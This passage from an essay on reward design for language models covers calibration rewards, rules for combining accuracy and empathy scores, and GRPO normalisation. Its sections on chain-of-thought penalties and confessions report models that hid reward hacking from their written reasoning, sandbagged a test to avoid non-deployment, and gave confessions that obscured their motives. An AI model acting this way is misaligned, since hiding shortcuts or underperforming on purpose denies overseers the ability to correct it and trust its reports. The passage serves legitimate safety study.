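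To improve the analyses, Damani and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the calibration error slightly, to 0.08, but accuracy on subjects outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% without the extra stage. They suspect that imitating the examples made the model forget other things.

### When the stated confidence doesn't move

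Later researchers had trouble repeating this success on a different model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with the same kind of reward on trivia questions, again with 32 replies per question. None changed the model's stated confidence. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so the reward may still work on this model. They switched to supervised fine-tuning, which reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

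One likely reason is that the squared penalty for moderate overconfidence is small. If the model had a 76% chance of being right on every question, stating 92% would lower its reward by only 0.026 per answer on average. At that stated confidence, the rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by 1.84. The training algorithm has to detect a small, steady difference among much larger swings that are unrelated to the stated number.

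*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to another obstacle: the policy learns only from the confidence values it writes. Suppose it gives four answers to a question, two right and two wrong, and states 0.9 each time. The right answers receive a reward of 0.99 and the wrong ones −0.81. Training makes the right answers more likely, but without a reply at 0.5 for comparison, the policy can't learn whether 0.5 would have been better. A model that habitually writes "90%" may therefore keep doing so, however good the reward formula is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes more generally that such a reward gives the right incentive but can't guarantee calibration, so developers still have to check it on questions the model hasn't seen.

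*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning, to try to give training more information. This may help with a model that states the same number at the end of every reply. It doesn't help with questions that have no known answer, because c is then unknown. An AI judge could supply a value for c, but q would then estimate how likely the judge is to approve. For advice about a marriage, that may be very different from the chance that the advice is good.

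### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model about to cheat on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem may state this plan in its chain of thought. It seems natural to penalise the model whenever it states such a plan.

Google found out by accident what such a penalty can do. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Three things changed over the course of training:

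- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who watched only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by about a quarter. For a rough calculation, suppose the number of shortcuts grew in line with their traces in the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which about 11 were silent, there would be 126 at the end, of which about 46 were silent. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so much of the 61% drop would have come from the model writing about its shortcuts in fewer or vaguer words.

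A shortcut can still earn the reward for a finished task, and the penalty applies when the reasoning reveals the shortcut. The policy can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts, but then it loses reward on tasks it can't otherwise solve. It loses almost nothing if it keeps taking shortcuts and leaves them out of the text. This is a small, real example of Byrnes's worry that penalizing misbehavior can amount to penalizing getting caught.

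In a comparable Google run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run. This is still only one pair of small runs, which Google analysed after the fact, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The direction of the effect is easier to believe because it is what we would expect from the incentive.

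Dragan and Popa use the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Training still changes that text along with the rest of the reply. But if the scorer doesn't receive the reasoning, a frank passage and an evasive one that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't particularly favour hiding anything. Written reasoning is unusual among the four kinds of transparency because a designer probably protects it best by leaving it out of the reward.

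Rewarding a model for mentioning its shortcuts looks no safer. The model could mention shortcuts it hadn't taken, or take more of them to earn the reward for mentioning them. Scoring this fairly would require comparing what the model wrote with the real causes of its answer, which nobody can yet observe reliably.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't ensure that it stays honest either. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, as measured by the CoTControl benchmark, and that in October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than any newer model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model with that ability could leave things out of its reasoning if it had another motive.

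### Confessions

A different way to get a frank account is to ask for it afterwards and score it separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this method. Once the model has answered, a message from the system asks it for a report on its answer, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report has three parts:

1. The model lists the instructions and aims that the answer should have satisfied, including unstated ones.
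2. It assesses, with evidence, whether the answer satisfied each of them.
3. It lists anything that was uncertain or ambiguous, or that called for a difficult judgement.

A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score is used only to train the confession, and the reward for the main answer stays the same whatever the model admits. Suppose the model cheats on a programming task and gets full marks from the tests. If it admits this in the confession, it keeps the full marks and also earns the honesty reward. If the two rewards were combined in a weighted sum, the same admission could lower the accuracy reward by more than it raised the honesty reward.

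Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime. They argue, without assuming that the judge of the confession is hard to fool, that admitting a fault is usually easier than keeping up a lie about it. Suppose a programming problem is so difficult that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. If the model falsely claims in its confession to have solved the problem, it may again fool the judge half the time. But it can instead show exactly how it tricked the tests, which a judge can easily verify. As long as this truthful report convinces the judge more than half the time, the model earns more reward by confessing honestly.

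This relies on an admission being easier to judge than the main answer. A judge has to find every fault in the main answer, but only has to check the fault that the model has admitted.

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. The tasks required sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. One task, for example, was to write a letter from a chef in which sentences of 12 and 18 words alternate. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge often accepted the label. During training, the judge became worse at catching such failures in the main answers. But the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

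The model's confession about the chef's letter is accurate about the result but much less clear about what the model was trying to do. In OpenAI's published version, which is paraphrased and cut in places, the model reports that it labelled each sentence but still missed the required counts. It describes this as a failed attempt, while OpenAI describes the labels as a trick to fool the grader.

A similar result appeared in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit, and its measured honesty on this test went down. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases. But developers need to know the motive to distinguish a model that can't do arithmetic from one that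 is hiding its ability.

For the main results, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking and ran it on a range of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, none of which it had trained on. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all replies, including the good ones, so if the model had misbehaved in 40 replies out of 100, it would have left about one in nine of its failures unconfessed. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so they might remain useful if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

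### Doubts about confessions

Some safety researchers outside OpenAI question whether the training makes models more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before this training. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed the untrained model's mistakes, they found no deliberate omissions, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. The training might just have made its reports more thorough. OpenAI's researchers accept that this may be part of the explanation, and they point out that their tests used a different question from the judge's in training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned what the judge rewarded. A more telling experiment would start with a model that lies in its confessions and test whether the training stops it.

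*How confessions can keep language models honest* mentions a comparison with a model that had the same training without confessions. Barak and colleagues report that, with a newer version of the training, the clearest change came in cases of real misbehaviour. The model more often stated that its actions had caused it to fail an objective, and was less often merely unsure whether anything had gone wrong. This makes the reports more useful to readers, whether or not it counts as honesty.

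Other critics accept the argument about easy admissions but think it fails for subtle cheating. In one of their examples, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing that a model has tampered with something. If the model explains what it did, there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands the explanation and marks the report as inaccurate. The model then does better by admitting to a few small faults and leaving out the tampering, unless the penalty for concealment is more than fifty times the loss from a misunderstood admission. OpenAI's researchers reply that they penalise such omissions heavily and are looking at giving the judge more computing time than the model it judges. This could help with cheating that a careful judge can follow, but it won't help much where even a careful judge can't tell whether a report that nothing went wrong is true. Capable models will probably produce more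 such cases.

Researchers also disagree about whether models need a separate place for honesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work at Anthropic in which training a model to be more honest in ordinary chat also improved its reports about itself. The Anthropic researchers also tried giving the model a specially marked section for honest statements, but it worked no better than the general training. The same paper discusses self-report fine-tuning, in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admit to hidden aims. That method is supervised, so it is weaker evidence about what a reward for honesty would do.

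*Split Personality Training* also points out that keeping the two rewards separate doesn't fully separate their effects. The confession's score never enters the reward for the main answer, but the same network produces both, so an update that improves confessions can also change the answers, for better or worse. The paper instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers switch off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't affect that answer.

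Even an honest model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. Almost all the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its error. If a model believes that antibiotics cure flu, it will report that a reply saying so was accurate. A confidence reward is more useful here because it can teach a model that it is often wrong about a certain kind of question, even when it can't find the error in a particular answer.

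A confession may also miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about, because the model judges its answer against a list of instructions, one by one. Written reasoning has no fixed structure and can reveal such a problem by chance. Barak and colleagues tested whether confessions help an AI monitor detect what influenced a model's answer, such as a hint in the prompt. In many of the tests, a monitor with access to confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though in some the confessions helped. They note that the tests didn't suit confessions especially well, since using a hint doesn't usually break instructions.

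Finally, a confession comes after the answer. If the model tells the person with flu that the tablets will soon bring relief, a truthful confession may help the developer find the fault, but the person may already have taken the tablets. A developer could ask for the confession before showing the reply and hold back any reply the model admits is bad, but that would delay every answer, and the person would still need a better one.

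## Ways of combining several rewards into one

OpenAI can keep the reward for a confession separate from the reward for the answer because the model writes two separate texts. Accuracy and empathy are usually qualities of the same reply, and the training algorithm needs one number for that reply. The designer has to pick a rule for combining the scores, and this choice alone can change which reply scores highest. The table applies six rules to the three replies about antibiotics. The formulas use only accuracy (A) and empathy (E) because transparency is the same for all three.

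| Rule | Formula | Reply A: correct, cold | Reply B: half-corrects, fairly kind | Reply C: comforting, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5·A + 0.5·E | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Product | A·E | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 / (1/A + 1/E) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | the smaller of A and E | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gate on accuracy | A + E if A ≥ 0.8, otherwise A | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
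| Strict priority | compare A, and use E only to break ties | first | second | third |

### Weighted sums

Reply B can't win under a weighted sum if the weights are non-negative and not both zero. Replies A and C average 0.55 on both accuracy and empathy, while B has 0.5 on each, so the average reward of A and C is higher than B's and at least one of them must beat it. A wins if accuracy has more weight than empathy, and C wins if it has less. As a designer gradually raises the weight on empathy, the best reply therefore switches directly from A, which is true but cold, to C, which is comforting but false, skipping the compromise, B.

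This limit is well known. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some of the best available trade-offs don't win under any linear weighting. Reply B is one of them, because no other reply beats it on both qualities and it falls below the straight line between A and C. If B scored 0.6 on both qualities, it would lie above the line and win with equal weights.

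The drift penalty makes the result slightly less extreme. If the reference model gives the three replies equal probability, then with equal weights and a penalty strength of 0.1, B has a probability of about 23%, and A and C have 38% each.

### Products, harmonic means and minimums

B wins under the product, the harmonic mean and the minimum because all three mark down a reply that does very badly on one quality. PERM uses a harmonic mean for this reason, though only to combine its three empathy scores.

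B may be the wrong reply to reward most, since it tells a person with flu that antibiotics would perhaps do no harm. Under the product, B scores 0.15 more than the average of the other two replies, while A and C each score 0.075 less than the average of their rivals. Training would discourage A, the correct answer, exactly as much as C, the false one, because the formula treats accuracy and empathy alike. A designer can change this by adding exponents, as in A^w · E^(1−w), where a larger w gives accuracy more influence. Reply A overtakes B once w passes about 0.7.

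Products also depend on where a scale starts. Adding 1 to every empathy score doesn't change the ranking under a weighted sum, because every reply gains the same amount. Under the product, the three replies would now score 1.1, 0.75 and 0.2, and A would rank first. This is awkward for reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural zero. Weighted sums depend instead on a scale's units, so doubling every empathy score doubles empathy's influence, while a product would keep the same ranking.

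A score of exactly zero causes more trouble when rewards are multiplied. The reply about the housing benefit form scores zero on EPITOME because it gives only practical information. Its total reward is therefore zero however accurate it is, no higher than that of a reply that is both rude and wrong. The lowest score affects the product most, which is a problem if that score is the least reliable.

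Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, tested how much the choice of rule matters. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of replies on about a dozen principles, including factuality, empathy and sycophancy, and a separate preference model learned to score each principle. Williams then combined the scores in several ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a softer version of the minimum, the median and the geometric mean (a root of the product). All of them predicted human choices better than a single preference model did. GPT-4-Turbo then judged small models trained with each rule. All of these models beat the one trained on a single score, but the differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise.

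That result is surprising, given how differently the rules treat replies A, B and C. It probably arises because the rules mostly agree when one reply is better on nearly every count. They disagree when replies trade one quality for another, and ordinary chat prompts may not force a weak model to make many such trades. Williams's experiment is good evidence that a designer needn't worry much about the formula for everyday questions, but much weaker evidence that this holds for delivering bad medical news.

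### Diminishing returns

Another approach is to reshape each score before adding them up. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow the idea from economics, where a loaf of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person and very little to someone with a full larder. Each score s has a threshold t that counts as satisfactory. In the version that worked best for them, the transformed score is

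f(s) = ln(1 + s − t) if s is above t

f(s) = k·(s − t) if s is at or below t

The logarithm makes each further gain above the threshold add less to the reward. Below the threshold, a value of k greater than 1 increases the penalty for every shortfall.

The thresholds largely determine which reply wins. Suppose k is 2 and the designer sets thresholds of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for empathy. The replies score −0.22, −0.42 and −0.87, and A wins. With a threshold of 0.4 for both, they score −0.13, 0.19 and −0.13, and B wins. The designer still has to decide how accurate a reply must be, and has to state that decision explicitly as a threshold.

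Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and transformed only the harmlessness score. A larger Gemma model compared the resulting model's replies with those of a model trained on the untransformed sum. The table also shows the results of removing one half of the transformation. Its win rates exclude ties.

| Version | Wins on harmlessness | Ties on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness | Ties on helpfulness |
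|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Extra penalty for low scores only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |
| Diminishing returns for high scores only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |

Compared with the plain sum, the full transformation made replies more harmless without making them less helpful. But the extra penalty alone did almost as well overall, and diminishing returns alone made the model dodge questions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note the dodging but don't explain it. It's puzzling because flattening the harmlessness score should have reduced the incentive for overly cautious replies. Perhaps runs of this kind vary a lot. Most of the benefit seems to come from penalizing bad scores more heavily, not from the diminishing returns.

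### Gates and priority orders

A gate is the most direct way to prevent empathy from making up for an error. With an accuracy gate at 0.8, only reply A gets credit for empathy, and it has so little that it wins almost entirely on accuracy. Replies B and C still receive their accuracy scores, so the policy can learn that B is less wrong than C. A harsher gate that gives zero reward below the threshold would remove this distinction.

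Once a reply meets the threshold, higher empathy can again make up for lower accuracy. A reply with accuracy 0.8 and empathy 1.0 gets 1.8, more than a fully accurate reply with empathy 0.7. The gate also turns small scoring errors near the threshold into large changes in reward. A reply with empathy 0.9 and accuracy 0.79 gets 0.79, but if the checker scores its accuracy as 0.81, it gets 1.71. A gate therefore works better with an accuracy check that rarely makes mistakes near the threshold, such as a comparison with a known answer, than with an AI judge's impression.

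A strict priority order ranks replies by accuracy and uses empathy only to break ties. This works well when accuracy is scored as simply right or wrong, because many replies tie. It works badly with fine-grained scores. A cruel reply scoring 0.91 for accuracy would beat a kind one scoring 0.90, even though no judge can reliably measure a difference of 0.01.

When accuracy is scored as right or wrong, a weighted sum can produce the same order. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and empathy lies between 0 and 1, any weight on empathy below 1 keeps every right answer ahead of every wrong one. But if all the replies in a group are wrong, the empathy term alone decides their advantages, and training reinforces the most empathetic wrong answer. The gate in the table avoids this because it gives wrong answers no credit for empathy.

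### Good averages and lopsided replies

So far the rules have scored one reply at a time. Suppose a policy gives reply A to half its users and reply C to the other half. Its accuracy and empathy both average 0.55, so it scores higher on both measures than a policy that always gives reply B. But no user gets a reply that scores 0.55 on both, because half get a cold correction and the other half get a false promise.

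A designer can apply the product in two ways, and they disagree about this policy:

- The product of the averages is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, which beats B's 0.25.
- The average of the products is 0.10, which is well below B's 0.25.

The scalarised expected return averages each reward over many runs, then combines the averages into one score. The expected scalarised return combines the rewards within each run, then averages the resulting scores. The two are always equal when the rewards are combined by a weighted sum, but they can differ under other methods. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an extreme example in which one policy averages 50% more of both rewards than another, yet its combined score is zero in every run.

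The right version depends on who bears the result. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of treatment plans that trade a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome rather than the average over all patients. The same is true of people who ask an assistant about antibiotics. Averages make more sense for something that matters only in total, such as the company's computing bill.

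According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), most work on reinforcement learning with several rewards scores the averages, partly because many standard algorithms can't score each outcome separately when rewards arrive over many steps. This difficulty doesn't arise when training on single replies. GRPO scores each reply separately, so a designer who multiplies the rewards for each reply protects individual users.

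In a conversation, the reward also depends on when the designer combines the scores. Suppose an assistant's first message is pure comfort (accuracy 0.1, empathy 1.0) and its second is a plain correction (accuracy 1.0, empathy 0.1). If the designer multiplies the scores message by message, each message earns 0.10, and the policy would do better to send two messages that each mix comfort and correction. If the designer averages each quality over the conversation and then multiplies, the original conversation earns 0.30 and beats the mixed messages. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes the first method as treating each step as a separate trade-off, and notes that ordinary reinforcement learning does this by default. For someone who is frightened, comfort followed by facts may well be better, provided the comfort contains no false promise and the person stays for the second message.

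### Constraints with adjustable penalties

Designers can also set a constraint, for example to make replies as empathetic as possible while keeping average accuracy at 0.8 or more. Training usually turns this into a reward with an adjustable weight, λ:

R = E + λ·(A − 0.8)

The training program raises the weight λ when average accuracy is below 0.8 and lowers it, though never below zero, when average accuracy is above 0.8. The designer therefore chooses a level of accuracy, and training determines the weight. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite Moskovitz and colleagues, who had earlier trained language models in a similar way, with a threshold for each reward.

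With our three replies, C earns the most when λ is below 1 and A earns the most when it is above 1. At exactly 1 they tie at 0.3, while B earns 0.2. The best policy that meets the constraint gives reply A about 78% of the time and reply C about 22%, for an average accuracy of exactly 0.8 and an average empathy of 0.3. Mixing A with B instead would also meet the constraint, but with an average empathy of only 0.26.

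So more than one user in five would hear that the tablets will soon bring relief, and the constraint would still be satisfied. The constraint limits only an average, which is easy to miss because a constraint sounds like a guarantee. To protect each user, the designer needs a limit on each reply, which a gate provides.

### Training several models and choosing afterwards

With all of these rules, the designer must decide on the trade-off before seeing the results. Vamplew and colleagues prefer to learn a set of policies that cover different trade-offs, choose one, and review the choice after seeing how the policy behaves. People may find it easier to choose between two models' replies to a frightened patient than to say whether empathy should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.4. If they change their minds, they can pick another policy without training a new one.

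Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* that training many separate policies is inefficient for large language models. A more efficient method is to train a few policies, perhaps one per quality, and combine them, for instance by averaging their parameters. Kong and colleagues say this may fail when the qualities compete, and in their own earlier work the combined model performed worse than models trained in the ordinary ways.

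Choosing among models after training also can't recover a trade-off that training never produced. If the only possible replies are A, B and C, and a designer trains ten models on weighted sums with ten different weights, none of the ten will favour B. To make B available, the designer has to include models trained with other rules for combining the rewards.

### Where the weights come from

Many designers set weights by hand. For example, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching for documents, and adds a bonus with a weight of 0.25 for progress in finding the right ones. Both the answer score and the bonus lie between 0 and 1, so a fully right answer always outranks a fully wrong one, while the bonus can still separate answers of similar quality. Before settling on 0.25, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often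 the bonus reversed the order of two answers or turned a positive advantage negative. This check takes little compute, and a designer could run it on an empathy term before training anything. It measures how often the extra term overrules accuracy, but the designer still has to decide whether it should.

A designer can also learn the weights from human choices. Williams fitted them with logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum that best predicts which of two replies people preferred. Only the sycophancy principle got a negative weight, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic replies. Learned weights reproduce whatever is wrong with the choices they come from. But keeping the scores separate at least makes the fault visible, and Williams notes that a designer could set the sycophancy weight to zero or make it positive. Doing so slightly lowered agreement with the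 human choices, which may be acceptable in this case.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights without consulting human choices at all. They had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate about 70,000 pairs of replies against ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy of the ratings, which measures how widely they spread:

H = −Σ p(z)·ln p(z)

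Here p(z) is the share of replies that received rating z. If every reply gets the same rating, the entropy is zero. It is highest when the ratings spread evenly over all the levels. Li and colleagues found that rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the reply that people preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j / τ)

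where τ controls how severely it marks down high entropy, with a default of 2. A very large τ makes the weights equal.

On a benchmark of safety choices, a reward model with ENCORE's weights picked the right reply 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a small trained network. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. These gains are useful and need almost no extra computing, but they only measure the reward model's choices. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with it.

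Their explanation is that ratings with high entropy resemble random guessing. They also prove that a rule which doesn't rate better replies above worse ones will get almost no weight if training learns the weights from preferences. But that proof is about uninformative ratings, and entropy measures how spread out the ratings are. A perfect judge could spread ratings evenly from 1 to 5 because the replies vary that much, while a useless judge that gave everything a 4 would have zero entropy and get the largest possible weight. The correlation held for ten safety rules, but the proof doesn't guarantee it for other qualities.

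### What ENCORE would do to empathy

Suppose an AI judge marks 90% of replies as accurate and the rest as inaccurate, and spreads its empathy ratings evenly over five levels. The entropies are 0.33 for accuracy and 1.61 for empathy, so ENCORE would give them weights of about 0.66 and 0.34. With these weights, the cold correction in the antibiotics example would get the highest combined reward.

Now suppose the judge is lenient, giving 90% of replies 4 out of 5 for empathy and the rest 5 out of 5. The entropy falls to 0.33 and the two weights become equal. The weight on empathy has risen even though the empathy score now distinguishes very few replies. Merging the five levels into two could have much the same effect, since a scale with fewer levels has a lower maximum entropy.

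People disagree a good deal about empathy, but ENCORE's weights wouldn't reflect this, because all its ratings come from one model. A designer could pool many people's ratings instead. Their disagreements would often widen the spread of ratings and lower empathy's weight. That would limit the damage from an unreliable score, but it would also weight a quality by how consistently people can judge it rather than by how much it matters. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed well about whether a reply asked about someone's feelings and poorly about whether it showed understanding of them. A rule that favours whatever people rate consistently would therefore give more weight to asking about feelings than to showing understanding of them.

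It would probably be better to estimate reliability directly, by checking how often the judge ranks replies in the same order as the people who received them, and to decide separately how important empathy is. Its importance also varies with the prompt, but ENCORE uses the same weights for every reply, so it would give empathy the same weight for a bereaved daughter as for someone converting miles to kilometres.

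### Whether one number is enough

A dispute about whether a single reward can express several goals underlies these choices. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Silver and colleagues also write that a scalar reward signal, which is a single number, "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

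Vamplew and colleagues reply that people don't always want a weighted combination, as reply B illustrates. They add that even if evolution has a single objective, the animals it produced have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose relative importance changes with circumstances. They also argue that separate rewards help explain what went wrong, because they show which goal the agent sacrificed for which, whereas a single reward shows only that the agent's action had the highest reward.

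The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Silver and colleagues mainly ask which abilities could arise from pursuing a reward. They separate this question from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals can be expressed as rewards. A designer who wants an assistant to be both truthful and kind needs to know about the reward hypothesis.

Several formal results bear on it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a designer who has several rewards and some rule for ranking policies by their average total on each. They ask when a single reward, depending only on the current situation and action, would rank all policies the same way. They prove that this is possible only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward can express any of these rules:

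- Put the first average first and use the next only to break ties.
- Make the lowest average as high as possible.
- Meet as many thresholds as possible.
- Maximise one average while keeping another above a threshold.

Skalse and Abate's result is consistent with the table of rules, where a product or a minimum gave each reply a single number. The table's formulas apply to individual replies, while the result concerns rules applied to averages. A designer can use any formula to score a finished reply, but no score for individual replies will make training maximise the lower of average accuracy and average empathy. This limitation matters less than it may seem for an assistant that should treat each user well.

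The result also depends on what it means to express a goal. If the goal is one particular way of behaving, a single reward can always express it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this with a reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other, which only helps someone who already knows the right reply to every prompt. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones, because training rarely reaches the best policy.

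*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists five conditions that a set of preferences must meet for a single reward to capture it. Constraints can break one of these, independence, which holds that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when each carries the same chance of being replaced by some third option. The paper gives an abstract example, but the antibiotics replies can also show the failure. Suppose the goal is to maximise average empathy while keeping average accuracy at 0.5 or more. Always giving B is then better than always giving C, because C breaks the constraint. But if half the users receive A in either case, mixing A with B gives an average empathy of 0.30, and mixing A with C gives 0.55. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so C becomes the better choice for the other half.

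Defenders of the single reward can say that this goal is at fault, not the reward. A person with flu gains nothing from the accuracy of other people's replies, so those replies shouldn't make it acceptable to mislead that person. This seems right for accuracy, but it's less convincing where users share a limited resource. If an assistant can refer people to human counsellors, but there are only enough counsellors for 5% of conversations, the decision to refer one person reasonably depends on how many others need a counsellor.

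Completeness, another of the five conditions, requires every pair of options to be ranked or judged equally good. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that this is always appropriate, since some values may have no common measure. They suggest being open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't claim that rewards are useless. Someone might believe, for example, that no amount of comfort is worth a given amount of truth, and vice versa. An assistant still has to reply to the person with the leftover antibiotics, so its behaviour will favour one or the other whatever its designer believes. Recording the separate scores, even though the update uses only their combination, at least lets the designer see which value was sacrificed.

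## Why the weights a designer sets are not the weights training applies

If a designer gives accuracy and empathy equal weight in a weighted sum, training may still follow the empathy scores almost entirely. GRPO uses only the differences between replies to the same prompt, so a term whose scores differ widely across those replies affects training more than one whose scores barely differ.

### From a total reward to an advantage

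With several terms, GRPO first adds them into one total for each reply, R = w_a·A + w_e·E. It then compares the totals within the group:

advantage = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average. Dividing by it discards the size of the differences between scores. With equal weights of 0.5, the three antibiotics replies had totals of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.55, which give advantages of 0.58, −1.15 and 0.58. Totals of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same advantages, so training discourages reply B, which trails by 0.05, as strongly as if it trailed by 0.8.

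Writing out the total shows what each term contributes:

advantage = [w_a·(A − average A) + w_e·(E − average E)] / (standard deviation of R)

A reward term affects training only through how far each reply's score on that term is from the group's average. The typical distance is the standard deviation, so the term's typical contribution is its weight times its standard deviation. If every reply in the group gets the same accuracy score, accuracy has no influence, whatever its weight.

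Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. A correlation of 1 means that the advantage follows the term exactly. For independent terms and large groups, their result comes to

correlation of term k with the advantage = w_k·σ_k / √(Σ_j (w_j·σ_j)²)

where σ_k is the standard deviation of term k. Suppose accuracy and empathy have equal weights, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. The denominator is √(0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.41, so the correlations are about 0.24 for accuracy and 0.97 for empathy. To give them equal influence, the designer would have to give accuracy four times the weight.

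The problem gets worse if the two terms conflict, because the general formula includes how they vary together. With these spreads, a correlation of −0.25 between accuracy and empathy reduces accuracy's correlation with the advantage to zero. If the correlation between accuracy and empathy is −0.5, accuracy's correlation with the advantage falls to −0.28. Training would then tend to favour the less accurate replies, even though the designer gave accuracy and empathy equal positive weights.

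The spread of each score also changes as the model learns. If accuracy is scored 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, its standard deviation is 0.5 when half the replies are right, 0.3 when 90% are right and about 0.1 when 99% are. Accuracy therefore has less influence on training as mistakes become rare, even if the remaining mistakes are dangerous.

### Rescaling each term

The repair in MO-GRPO is to standardise each term before adding them, which means subtracting the term's group average and dividing by its own standard deviation:

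advantage = (A − average A)/σ_a + (E − average E)/σ_e

Once the scores are standardised, two independent terms each have a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage. The units no longer matter, so a judge can score empathy out of 1 or out of 100. A designer who wants accuracy to count twice as much can multiply its standardised score by two.

Ichihara and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem with 50 possible actions and three noisy rewards. Ordinary GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. They then trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Across the test texts, the readability scores spread roughly three times as widely as the accuracy scores. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations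 with those of the untrained model.

| Training method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

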